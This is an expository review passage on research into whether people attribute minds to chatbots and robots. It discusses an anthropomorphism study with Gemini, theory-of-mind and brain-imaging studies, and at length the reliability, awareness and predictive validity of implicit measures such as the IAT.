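*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) applied AnthroScore to what ordinary people wrote. 1,101 adults chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers instructed one version to act as if it were sentient and had emotions, a body and a personal history, and to make friends with users. They instructed the other to claim none of these things and to avoid the word "I". All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

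Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on four of the five Godspeed anthropomorphism scales, which the researchers called the explicit measure. The human-like version averaged 4.00 out of 5 and the other version 3.25. On the scale from unconscious to conscious, the averages were 3.83 and 3.23.

For what they called the implicit measure, the researchers asked participants, "What is your impression of the chatbot that you just interacted with?" Participants answered in at least three sentences, and the researchers calculated the AnthroScore of each answer. In the median description of the human-like version, a human pronoun was four times as likely as a non-human one, compared with three times as likely for the other version.

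This measure is a behavioural indicator based on wording, and "implicit" is the wrong word for it. Participants answered a direct question about the chatbot, and nothing suggests that they had to hurry or could not change their wording. A written paragraph does not meet Corneille and Gawronski's definition of "implicit" because it is neither a test of performance nor especially automatic. The scoring was indirect, though, since participants probably didn't expect anyone to calculate the odds of a pronoun.

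Even if both groups attributed the same degree of mind to the chatbot, accurate descriptions of its two versions would differ because the versions behaved differently. A participant who thought the whole performance was fake might still write that the chatbot "told me about its childhood and tried to cheer me up".

People's wording also separated the groups less clearly than their ratings did. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had met the human-like version would have the higher questionnaire score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. For AnthroScore, the figure implied by the published test statistic is about 52% if the researchers scored every description, and higher if they had to leave some out. These results give no reason to think that people's wording revealed an attribution that their ratings did not show.

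The Behavioral AI Anthropomorphism Scale has an equally misleading name, because it is a questionnaire in which people report how they behave with chatbots, for example whether they return courtesies. Ibrahim, Telle and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Gender similarity effects in human-AI interaction*, a study of 933 people. They call it a "behavioral self-report instrument", which is accurate if the emphasis is on "self-report". Users who have apologised to ChatGPT can leave that out if it embarrasses them, and may not remember it if they apologised from habit.

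The scale may still be useful. Its scores explained 6 to 7 percentage points more of the differences in people's trust than a questionnaire about human-like attributions did alone, even though the two overlapped heavily. People may find it easier to say what they do than what they believe. Researchers could check how accurately people report their behavior by comparing their answers with their chat logs.

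### Can people read a robot's mind?

"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others think, want or feel. Psychologists often test it with short stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who says Sally will look in the basket has taken her false belief into account.

Jaime Banks gave adults five theory-of-mind tests about a character that was either one of three robots or a human. The tests included understanding a false belief, judging emotions from a face or a voice, and making sense of a white lie. People showed similar signs of inferring mental states in the robots and the human, as long as the robots' social cues were similar to the human's and easy to interpret. But those signs were unrelated to whether people said the robot had a mind. In *The robotic mentalist*, Finkel and Krämer (2022) summarise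 this research as suggesting that people implicitly reason about robots and humans in much the same way, and that most of the difference appears when they deliberately consider whether a robot has a mind.

This looks like the pattern a hidden attribution would produce, but people can pass a false-belief test without attributing beliefs to anything. For example, a driver who knows that her satnav has last year's map can predict that it will direct her over a bridge that has since closed, without supposing that it believes anything.

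The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence. In two of the five tests, only about 10% to 20% of people explained what they saw in terms of intentions or emotions, and when an answer is that rare, it is hard to detect a relation with anything else. The similarity between robots and humans may also have limits, since the title of *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) describes an exception.

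Finkel and Krämer ran an experiment in which 200 people received gift recommendations from Pepper, a humanoid robot, and varied how well Pepper seemed to understand other minds. They suspected that people cannot report social reactions they don't notice, so they measured the robot's credibility both indirectly and with direct questions. Neither measure differed significantly between the versions, so measuring credibility indirectly did not reveal a significant effect that the direct questions had missed.

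### Inside the scanner

Some parts of the brain become more active when people think about what others are thinking. They include the temporoparietal junction, behind and above the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* lists several studies in which these regions responded differently depending on whether people believed they were dealing with a human or a machine. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that activity in this network of regions differed between a chatbot's text and a person's even when participants could not tell the two apart.

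That last result is the closest thing here to unconscious knowledge, but it isn't the kind of result that would reveal a hidden attribution of mind. The participants' brains responded differently to humans and chatbots, though the participants didn't notice a difference. A hidden attribution would be more like the reverse, in which a person reports a difference but her brain responds to both in the same way.

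Metzgar's own experiment is unusually well designed. Twenty-three people each had 40 spoken conversations in a scanner, with partners that the researchers labelled as human or AI. Every partner was really an AI with the same instructions. Any consistent difference between the two kinds of conversation must therefore start with what participants believed about their partner.

Participants felt more connected to partners they thought were human, rated those conversations as better and said more in them. But they were about equally polite to both, and mentioned mental states more often with partners they thought were AIs. If politeness were the measure, we would conclude that people saw as much of a mind in the AI as in the human, and if mental-state language were, that they saw more. Neither conclusion fits well with the ratings. Perhaps people were curious and asked the "AI" about itself.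 A question like "Do you ever get lonely?" mentions a mental state, but a person might ask it because she doubts that the answer is yes. The difference in mental-state language could also be due to chance, as Metzgar compared a dozen features of language in only 23 people.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) reports that the AI had an advantage over humans only when the researchers labelled it as human. If people responded only to the conversation, and not to what they believed about its source, the label should have made no difference.

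Metzgar's imaging analysis compares the brain's response to speech under the two labels. This comparison can show that people distinguish humans from AI, but not how much of a mind they attribute to the AI. Testing that would require a third partner that almost nobody credits with a mind, such as a recorded telephone menu. If people who said that neither the "AI" nor the menu had a mind showed more activity for the "AI", the difference could reflect an unspoken attribution. It could also reflect attention, because the temporoparietal junction also responds to unexpected events, and a chatbot is less predictable than a menu.

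### Ruling out the other causes

Each of these indicators also has causes unrelated to attributing a mind. Most of these causes could be tested with a control condition, but few of the experiments above included one.

| Indicator | Another possible cause | How to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinder ratings when the machine itself asks | Changing rooms alters people's mood | People also rate something unrelated, such as the chair, in both rooms |
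| Thanks or apologies | Hope of better answers | Count only messages that users send after the last answer they need |
| Thanks or apologies | Habit | Compare with a chat window that shows only prewritten replies |
| Thanks or apologies | Play | Make courtesy cost money, and see who drops it |
| "He" or "she" | The machine's name or voice | Give the same system a neutral name and no voice |
| Mental verbs or a high AnthroScore | Convention | The same person describes a search engine |
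| Mental verbs or a high AnthroScore | Accurate description of human-like replies | People describe a fictional character with the same lines |
| "What do you think?" | A conventional way to ask for comments | Some users must ask "Is anything wrong with this?" instead, to see whether they mind the change |
| Confiding in a chatbot | Relief from writing things down | The same person writes in a private diary |
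| Self-reported conduct | Poor memory or embarrassment | Compare the answers with chat logs |
| Success on theory-of-mind tests | Reasoning about stored information | Replace the robot with an out-of-date satnav |
| Success on theory-of-mind tests | Following a story | Replace the robot with a puppet |
| Activity in brain regions for thinking about minds | Surprise or effort | Use equally surprising and difficult recorded speech |

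Habit is the hardest of these to rule out, because the more a machine resembles a person, the more it may trigger habits that people learned with one another. A telephone menu is therefore a poor comparison for ChatGPT. People might apologise to the menu less often only because it sounds less like a person and so triggers the habit less.

A prewritten chat window can help separate the effect of conversational style from that of mind attribution. Its replies would look like ChatGPT's, but users would know that a simple program was choosing them from a list that staff had written in advance. Suppose that 30 in every 100 users apologise to ChatGPT after typing an insult, 5 to a telephone menu and 27 to the prewritten window. The gap between ChatGPT and the menu might look like evidence of mind attribution, but the 27 apologies to the window show that conversational style accounts for nearly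 all of it. If only 6 apologised to the window, what users think about ChatGPT would probably matter. The researcher would then need to check whether the gap remained among users who deny that ChatGPT has feelings.

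## How reliable is one person's score on an implicit measure?

If people apologise to ChatGPT far more often than to a chat window with prewritten replies, users in general may attribute a mind to ChatGPT, but the comparison cannot show whether a particular user does. An Implicit Association Test (IAT) seems better suited to this, because each user sorts words for six minutes and gets their own score. But if a user scores 0.50 on Monday and 0.05 on Friday, it is hard to know what to conclude about them from either score.

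### Consistent today, different next week

To check the IAT's internal consistency, a researcher can split the trials from one sitting into odd and even trials, compute a D score for each half, and see whether people who score high on one half also score high on the other. To check its test-retest reliability, the researcher tests the same people again on another day and correlates their two scores.

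Greenwald and Lai combined results from 166 articles and found that the IAT's internal consistency averaged 0.80, but its retest correlation averaged only 0.50. Roughly speaking, 50% of the variance in people's scores lasts from one sitting to the next, 30% is common to the trials of one sitting but gone by the next, and 20% is random variation between trials.

The 30% could include the effects of a user's mood that day or the order of the two pairings, since people tend to respond more slowly in the second. If chatbots share a key with feeling words in the first pairing on Monday and in the second on Friday, the user's score will tend to be lower on Friday even if her associations haven't changed. The lasting half isn't all attitude either, because some people may always find it harder to switch between rules.

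Other implicit measures have the same problem, and several are worse:

| Measure | What people do | Internal consistency | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | Sort two pairs of categories with two keys | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Brief IAT | A shorter version with simpler instructions | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Single-target IAT | Sort one kind of target instead of two | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Affect misattribution procedure | Judge how pleasant an unfamiliar symbol is, just after seeing a picture | 0.81 | 0.52 |
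| Go/no-go association task | Press a key for some categories and do nothing for others | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Evaluative priming | Classify a word as positive or negative, just after seeing a picture | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The IAT's retest figure comes from 58 estimates, but the go/no-go task's comes from only five. Dacey and Coane used evaluative priming, which has the lowest figures here, to test how people read animals' faces. Greenwald and Lai give no figures for semantic priming or mouse tracking, which other researchers have used or proposed for studying what people think about robots.

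Questionnaire scores are more stable over time than scores on implicit measures. *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of measure on the same topics in two studies. They were about equally consistent within a sitting, but scores from different sittings correlated at 0.54 on average for the implicit measures and 0.75 for the questionnaires.

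### The margin of error around one score

A retest correlation describes a group of people. To turn it into a margin of error for one person, psychologists use the standard error of measurement:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people, and r is the retest correlation. Suppose a user's D score is 0.30, the standard deviation is 0.40 and r is 0.50. Then

SEM = 0.40 × √0.50 ≈ 0.28.

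A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.55, on either side of her score, so it runs from about −0.25 to 0.85. By the usual cut-offs, her association could be anything from slight in the opposite direction to strong in the expected direction.

Using the internal consistency of 0.80 in the formula instead gives a narrower interval, from about −0.05 to 0.65. This interval covers only the noise within one sitting, so it estimates what she would have scored that day on a test with thousands of trials, if it didn't tire her. The wider interval estimates her average score over many days. A claim that she unconsciously believes chatbots have feelings is presumably about more than one day, so it should be based on the wider interval.

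One questionnaire answer is not very precise either. If ratings of ChatGPT's capacity to feel have a standard deviation of 20 points and a retest correlation of 0.75, the standard error is 10 points, and a rating of 30 has a 95% interval of about 10 to 50.

### Intervals for each person

The formula gives everyone the same margin of error, although a steady participant's score is more precise than a distracted participant's. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2026) calculated a separate interval for each person with a method called bootstrapping. A computer draws at random from the person's responses, returning each to the pool before the next draw, until it has a new set of the same size. It scores this set and repeats the process 2,000 times. If the scores vary widely, the original score depended heavily on which responses the person happened to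 give.

Cummins and Hussey used existing data from 23,413 visitors to Project Implicit, a website where the public can take IATs. Visitors had taken some of the six measures in the table above, on race, politics or self-esteem. After they excluded careless or very inaccurate responses, each measure still had more than 6,000 completed tests.

For the race IAT, they worked out the intervals around the scores that Project Implicit used as cut-offs:

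| D score | Project Implicit's label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 |

A visitor with a score of 0 could therefore have had a moderate bias in either direction. The interval around a score of 0.35 only just excludes zero. Project Implicit used to give visitors these labels as personal feedback, but it has since changed the feedback, and Cummins and Hussey welcome the change.

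These intervals are about as wide as the one the formula gave for a single sitting, as expected, since bootstrapping also uses only the responses from one sitting. They don't account for how a person's answers might differ on another day, so even these intervals are too narrow for a claim about someone's lasting attitude.

To compare the six measures, Cummins and Hussey scored them all in the same way, as the probability that a random response under one condition would be larger (slower, for instance) than a random response under the other. A score of 0.5 means no difference. They then asked how many people had an interval that excluded 0.5, and how often a measure could tell two people apart. The IAT did best on both:

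| Measure | People distinguishable from "no difference", compared with the IAT | Pairs of people distinguishable, compared with the IAT |
|---|---|---|
| Brief IAT | 12 points fewer | 14 points fewer |
| Single-target IAT | 30 points fewer | 19 points fewer |
| Affect misattribution procedure | 49 points fewer | 30 points fewer |
| Go/no-go association task | 57 points fewer | 43 points fewer |
| Evaluative priming | 58 points fewer | 42 points fewer |

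In a third comparison, Cummins and Hussey calculated how much of the whole range of scores a typical person's interval covered, and found that the IAT had no clear advantage over the single-target IAT or the affect misattribution procedure.

Evaluative priming did badly even though its intervals were typically narrower than the IAT's (0.17 compared with 0.21), because people's scores on it were also closer together. A small error was enough to hide the differences between people.

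These intervals are all for the score, and the attitude behind it is even more uncertain because the test also picks up other things. Cummins and Hussey cite a calculation by Schimmack that accounts for this by replacing reliability in the formula with an estimate of the race IAT's validity. A D score of 0.30 then has an interval from −0.51 to 1.11, about 40% of D's possible range.

### Noise or a change of mind?

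A hunger questionnaire should give different results before and after lunch, and this doesn't make it unreliable. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (2025) notes that a retest correlation relies on the assumption that the thing measured is perfectly stable, so real changes like this are counted as error. People's associations may also change from week to week, in which case their IAT scores should change too.

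Moreau made a similar objection to Corneille and Gawronski's case for preferring questionnaires, arguing that stability over time matters for lasting traits but not for passing states. In *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’*, Corneille and Gawronski (2025) agree, but answer that psychologists often use implicit measures to predict what people will do later, and that they had this kind of research in mind. They add that questionnaires can also measure passing states, and that they know of no evidence that implicit measures do it better.

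Moreau's distinction matters for the user with the spreadsheet. She may attribute feelings to ChatGPT for only a minute or two after insulting it. A test taken in those minutes should give a different result from one taken on Friday, and the low correlation between them would not be a flaw in the test. But a company that wants to know whether she will come to depend on its chatbot over the next year needs to measure something more lasting.

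Researchers can separate change from noise by repeating the test at different intervals. If a user's scores agree when she takes two IATs ten minutes apart but not when she takes them two weeks apart, something about her or her circumstances has probably changed. If her scores disagree even after ten minutes, the test is noisy.

More than two sittings are better still. *Implicit attitude measures* (2001) measured attitudes to race on four occasions, two weeks apart, with three implicit measures and a questionnaire. In a design like this, if attitudes change gradually, sittings two weeks apart should agree better than sittings six weeks apart. Random noise should weaken all the correlations equally. A mood that lasts only a day should do the same, so the researcher also needs some repeats on the same day to distinguish mood from noise.

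The best evidence of real change would be a change the researcher had predicted. For example, half the participants could insult a chatbot just before their second IAT while the others type the same words into a blank document. If scores rose only among those who had insulted the chatbot, and fell back the next day, the rise would be hard to dismiss as noise.

Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) tried to separate change from noise in existing data. They combined six datasets with a total of 2,036 people who had each taken a race IAT twice, between a few minutes and two years apart. They applied a mathematical model to each person's correct and incorrect responses instead of using D scores. The model separately estimates several processes, including how strongly a person associates White people with "good" and Black people with "bad", and how well they work out which key is correct.

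The researchers then checked how precisely one sitting could measure each process. They simulated new responses from each person's estimates and applied the model to those responses. If the new estimates closely match the originals, one sitting provides enough information to measure the process, and a difference between sittings probably means the process changed. Otherwise, the difference could be noise.

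| Process | Match between original and simulated estimates | Agreement between sittings |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the correct key | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Associating White with "good" | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Associating Black with "bad" | 0.59 | 0.10 |

Neither association reached 0.70, the minimum match that Elder and colleagues had set as acceptable. They concluded that the associations might depend on circumstances or might be stable but measured with noise. A second model showed a similar pattern. In both models, people's accuracy at the task was more stable than their associations, which are what an IAT is supposed to measure.

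Noise could account for much of the instability. If an estimate correlates at 0.59 with the real strength of an association, then estimates from two sittings would correlate at only about 0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35, even if the association never changed. The correlation for associating White with "good" was 0.32, which is close to that, so there is little sign of real change. The correlation for associating Black with "bad" was 0.10, which is lower than noise alone would predict, so that association may have changed.

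Elder and colleagues also found little sign that people's associations were less consistent over longer gaps, as they would be if attitudes changed gradually. But with only six datasets, they could easily have missed such an effect. Their models also leave out response speed, so they may be noisier than D. The evidence favours noise as the explanation but doesn't rule out change. In either case, one score isn't enough to describe what someone believes in general.

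### Groups and single users

Random errors that make one person's score nearly useless mostly cancel out when many people's scores are averaged. Suppose 50 people take an IAT about robots' eyes, about as many as in each half of Hietanen and colleagues' study, and their scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The margin of error for the average is 1.96 × 0.40 / √50 ≈ 0.11, so the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.41. The margin of error for each person's score is still about 0.55.

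Group averages can also be stable over long periods. Greenwald and Lai describe research by Payne and colleagues, who averaged White Americans' race IAT scores by state and found that the averages were very stable over ten years. But averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares. For example, if "unfeeling" is an unflattering word, it can distort the average no matter how many people take the test.

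A test can predict something important across a group and still be unfit for diagnosing any one person in it. Nock and colleagues found that an IAT about death and suicide predicted people's odds of attempting suicide in the following six months. But Greenwald and Lai consider its retest reliability too low to justify using a single sitting to predict whether a particular patient will make an attempt.

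Labelling a user an "unconscious believer" would raise the same problem. Suppose a company gives 1,000 users an IAT about chatbots and feelings, and applies the label to anyone who scores at least 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.40 and a retest correlation of 0.50, about 190 users will get the label. If those users retake the test, only about 80 will get it again. A user who scored 0.90 the first time would score 0.60 on average the second time, because very high scores are usually partly luck.

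The company could get a better estimate by testing each user repeatedly and averaging the scores, much as doctors do with blood pressure. *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, an editorial in a psychology journal, reports that this can raise the retest correlation to 0.89. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n tests gives the same figure for eight IATs that each have a reliability of 0.50:

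8 × 0.50 / (1 + 7 × 0.50) ≈ 0.89

A user who averaged 0.30 over the eight tests would have an interval from about 0.10 to 0.50. The researcher could be fairly confident that the user's true score was above zero, but couldn't tell whether it was slight or moderate. The tests would take the user about 48 minutes of sorting words, ideally spread over eight different days, because her mood would affect all the tests if she took them in one afternoon. The editorial warns that repetition also makes people better at faking and more likely to drop out.

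### Do these figures apply to AI?

Cummins and Hussey's intervals come from tests about race, politics and self-esteem, and Elder and colleagues' figures come only from tests about race. No published study appears to report a retest correlation for an IAT about the minds of robots or chatbots, so nobody knows how stable one person's score on such a test is.

Reliability can depend heavily on the topic. According to the editorial, retest correlations are about 0.70 for IATs about politics but only about 0.50 for those about stereotypes. Associating robots with feeling is more like a stereotype than a political preference, because it links a category to a trait. Many people have also voted in several elections but have never thought about whether a chatbot can feel. Both points suggest a retest correlation nearer 0.50 for this association, though regular users with firm opinions about chatbots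 might be more consistent.

A researcher could easily measure this reliability by giving a few hundred chatbot users the same IAT twice on one day and again two weeks later, with the pairings in the same order each time. The users would also answer a questionnaire about chatbots' feelings at each sitting. If scores correlated at 0.80 on the same day and 0.50 two weeks later, the researcher would look for what had changed in between, such as how much people had used a chatbot. If scores correlated at only 0.50 on the same day, the researcher would change the test first.

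## Do implicit measures reveal unconscious attitudes, and do they predict behaviour?

Even if a user got the same high score every week on an IAT about chatbots and feelings, she might already know that she links the two, and her score might not help predict her behaviour. Psychologists have argued about both problems since the IAT appeared in 1998, mostly using tests about race.

### Can people predict their own scores?

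In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their results on five IATs, each about a different social group. Their predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though their answers to ordinary questions about the same groups matched their IAT scores poorly.

Hahn's main measure of accuracy compares each person's five predictions with that person's five scores. People do well on it if they predict their largest bias on the test where it is largest and their smallest where it is smallest, even if they underestimate all their biases. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 exact replications, all of which Hahn ran or closely supervised. After a statistical correction, people's predictions correlated with their scores at 0.56 on average, with 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online.

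People could predict their IAT scores without any self-knowledge, by guessing how most people score. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, tested this possibility with five IATs about gender stereotypes. Participants' own predictions matched their scores better than other participants' predictions or the typical pattern of scores did. The study is also relevant here because stereotypes are closer to mind attribution than likes and dislikes are.

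Morris and Kurdi (2023) raised a related worry, that people might infer their scores from facts an outsider could also know, such as their age. They ran eight studies with about 8,000 people and asked about a much wider range of topics than Hahn had. Participants could still predict their scores.

Both researchers have since found conditions in which people can't predict their implicit scores. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, point out that participants in earlier studies usually had similar implicit and explicit attitudes, so they could predict one from the other. In eight experiments with 6,794 people, the researchers introduced unfamiliar targets and moved participants' implicit and explicit evaluations of them in opposite directions. Participants' predictions were then poor or useless, and they often expected their implicit scores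 to move in the wrong direction.

Nudler, Morris and Kurdi found the same thing in *The Explicit Anchor*, with 3,182 people and made-up words. In experiments of this kind, a researcher might repeatedly show a word beside pleasant pictures while explaining that the word means the opposite of what the pictures show. People can reason that the word is unpleasant and still respond to it as pleasant when they have to be quick. When these two evaluations differed, people predicted their own fast responses less accurately than chance. They seem to have based their predictions on what they consciously thought of the word, assuming that their fast responses would match.

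These experiments are the best evidence so far that implicit measures can detect something people don't know about. They aren't conclusive, because predicting a test score takes more than knowing one's own attitude. Someone might briefly feel some warmth towards the word but dismiss it as irrelevant when predicting her score. The researchers could ask about that feeling directly, with a question such as "Setting aside what you know about this word, how does it feel?"

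Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, report a contrary result. They showed a new image 30 times, too briefly to notice, to some of their 204 participants and never showed it to the rest. Only the participants who had been shown the image predicted their implicit evaluations accurately. But the others may have had no particular evaluation to predict, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

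People can be unaware of an attitude, of its cause, or of its effect on their behaviour. The user with the spreadsheet might not know that she feels sorry for ChatGPT. Or she might know that, but not know where the feeling came from or that it makes her accept ChatGPT's advice. Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, found surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of any of the three. Gawronski (2019) traces many claims of unawareness to the mistaken assumption that an attitude measured indirectly must be unconscious.

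### One attitude or two?

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks measurement error explains why IAT scores and questionnaires agree so poorly. If he is right, implicit and explicit attitudes could still be the same thing.

In Replication Index's *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (2020), a post on his blog, he estimates that at most 20% of the variation in race IAT scores reflects racial attitudes. A score of that quality would correlate with the attitude at √0.20 ≈ 0.45. Suppose a questionnaire correlates with the same attitude at 0.80. Then, if their errors are unrelated, the two measures should correlate at only

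0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36,

even though there is just one attitude and nothing is hidden.

Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, gives the actual correlations from a large dataset that Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello collected:

| Topic | Questionnaire and IAT | Questionnaire and evaluative priming | IAT and evaluative priming |
|---|---|---|---|
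| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Political orientation | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

If the IAT and priming both measured a distinct implicit attitude, they should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a questionnaire. But on all three topics, the IAT correlated more strongly with the questionnaire than with priming. Priming is a very noisy measure, which lowers every correlation in the last two columns, so these figures can't rule out a distinct implicit attitude, but they give little reason to believe in one.

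Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham, in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021), reply that Schimmack's findings fit several existing theories. A person may have one attitude that affects both considered answers and fast responses. The IAT could then be a valid way to study how that attitude works when people have no time to think, even if it detects no second attitude. They also want psychologists to consider other kinds of evidence and apply different standards to different uses of the test. Schimmack objects that this leaves little reason to use an IAT instead of a cheaper questionnaire. He also sees it as a retreat from earlier claims that the test revealed something people could not report.

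Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham are right that a test can be useful without revealing a separate attitude. But using an IAT to argue that a user unconsciously believes a chatbot has feelings assumes that the test does reveal one, and their reply does not defend that assumption.

Vianello and Bar-Anan, in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?*, challenge Schimmack's statistics. They show that modelling the same data in other theoretically reasonable ways leads to different conclusions. They concede that the IAT has not been fully validated, but call it the best available candidate for measuring one person's automatic judgements.

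The choice of model can matter a great deal. The figures below are standardised effects from both models. Vianello and Bar-Anan's figures are given as Schimmack reproduced them. An effect of 0 means a factor adds nothing to the prediction.

| What the model predicts | Factor | Vianello and Bar-Anan | Schimmack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, from racial attitudes | Explicit | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| | Implicit | −0.12 | 0.09 |
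| Past voting, from political attitudes | Explicit | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| | Implicit | 0.66 | 0.11 |

Implicit political attitudes explain how people voted in one model, while explicit attitudes do in the other. According to Schimmack, the two political factors correlated at 0.9, so very few people were high on one and low on the other. The data therefore contain little information about which factor explains the votes, and small changes to a model can change the result. Schimmack says his model is simpler and fits better. A firm answer would require recruiting many people whose implicit and explicit attitudes clearly differ.

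### Measures that share a name

In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, the choice of implicit measure often changed the conclusion, although researchers often use the term as if any such test would do. The study compared the IAT, a single-category version, evaluative priming and another sorting task on 250 outcomes in ten areas, checking whether each test improved on self-report. The single-category IAT did so nearly twice as often as the next best test, and no two tests gave the same answer in more than 75% of the analyses.

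An agreement rate of 75% can be close to what chance would produce. If two unrelated tests each improved the prediction for a random 20% of outcomes, they would agree 68% of the time, mostly because neither helped.

Two IATs can also agree because they use the same sorting task. Schimmack compares them to two thermometers in direct sunlight, which agree with each other better than with a thermometer in the shade because the sun has heated both. Someone who finds it hard to switch between sorting rules may get unusual scores on every IAT, whatever its topic. A researcher who finds that an IAT about chatbots' feelings correlates with one about robots' feelings should add a third about something unrelated, such as flowers and insects. If the third correlated with them about as strongly, that would suggest the first correlation came from how people sort.

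### How well do the scores predict behaviour?

Three large meta-analyses have produced smaller and smaller estimates of how well the IAT predicts outcomes. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and outcomes such as behaviour and judgements, compared with 0.36 for self-report. On race, the IAT predicted better than self-report, with a correlation of 0.24 compared with 0.12. Oswald and colleagues (2013) looked only at race and ethnicity, found a correlation of about 0.15 for the IAT, and concluded that simple questionnaires predicted just as well. Kurdi and colleagues (2019) studied behaviour towards social groups, with more than 36,000 participants, and found a correlation of about 0.10.

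The figures differ partly because the analyses combined different studies. The 2009 analysis included topics such as political and consumer preferences, which people know well and act on directly. It also excluded outcomes if the researchers saw no theoretical reason for an IAT to predict them, whereas Oswald and colleagues kept those outcomes. In the 2019 analysis, correlations varied widely and were higher in studies designed to test the link between IAT scores and behaviour.

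A correlation of 0.10 is very small. If two people have different race IAT scores, the one with the more biased score will behave with more bias about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.27, the figure would be 59%.

The correlation may also be too high. Schimmack criticises the 2019 analysis for not correcting for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more easily. The analysis included a study of 12 people in which race IAT scores correlated at 0.58 with activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. If only 20% of the variation in IAT scores is valid, the underlying correlation would have to be 0.58 / √0.20 ≈ 1.3, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. Either the 20% estimate is too low or, more likely with 12 people, the 0.58 was largely due to chance.

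Researchers usually have a questionnaire as well, so they need to know how much the IAT adds to it. Suppose questionnaire answers correlate with a behaviour at 0.30, IAT scores correlate with it at 0.20, and the two measures correlate with each other at 0.30. The questionnaire alone explains 0.30² = 9% of the variation in the behaviour. The IAT's extra contribution is

(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30)² / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.013,

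so both together explain about 10.3%. If the two measures correlated at 0.67 instead, the IAT would add nothing, because everything useful in it would already be in the questionnaire. Schimmack reads the 2019 results as showing that even a perfectly reliable IAT would add about two percentage points.

A gain of this kind does not show that the IAT measures a separate attitude. In the earlier example, a questionnaire and an IAT correlate with a single attitude at 0.80 and 0.45. If that attitude correlates with behaviour at 0.30, adding the IAT raises the explained variation in behaviour from about 5.8% to 6.0%, because two imperfect measures capture the attitude better than one. Adding a second questionnaire instead might raise it more. With several thousand participants, the increase from the IAT would be statistically significant, and a researcher could mistake it for evidence of an unconscious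 attitude.

Statistical models can allow for some of this error. In *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji used an IAT about Black hair to predict people's judgements of a legal case. They scored the odd and even trials separately so that their model could estimate how noisy the test was. This deals with random variation between trials but not with the sunlight problem, since rule-switching would affect odd and even trials alike.

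Even the well-known result that an IAT about death and suicide predicts suicide attempts now looks less secure. Schimmack collected eight studies of whether such tests add to other predictors over the following three to six months. Five found a significant effect, but six of the eight came from one laboratory, and the first included only two attempts. He estimates that studies of this size should have succeeded 42% of the time, or about three or four times in eight, and suspects publication bias. Five successes could easily be chance, so the small number of attempts is the stronger reason for doubt.

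### Does changing the score change conduct?

A correlation can't show whether the association behind a score affects behaviour. Forscher and colleagues (2019) therefore combined nearly 500 studies that had tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. Many of the procedures changed scores, usually slightly, but these changes did not explain changes in behaviour. The procedures may have changed the scores without changing the associations behind them.

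Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical “Anomalies”?*, say this result is unsurprising. Pressing keys on an IAT is itself a behaviour, so nobody should expect it to cause other behaviour. If one attitude causes both, changing it should change both. But a procedure can also change the IAT score by affecting something else, such as how carefully people respond, and then other behaviour would stay the same.

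This is a good defence of the idea that implicit attitudes influence behaviour, but it gives little support for using the scores in practice. If a company added a warning to its chatbot and users' IAT scores for "chatbot" and "feeling" fell, the company would still have to check separately whether users had become less dependent on the chatbot.

### A joint study and a dispute over two IATs

Axt and colleagues (2025) examined racial bias in an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. Participants completed four implicit measures, several questionnaires and four behavioural tasks, one of which involved trusting a partner with money. In the published model, implicit and explicit attitudes were separate factors that correlated at 0.41, and the implicit factor had an effect of 0.16 on behaviour. The researchers said the results could be viewed as encouraging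 for the usefulness of indirect measures.

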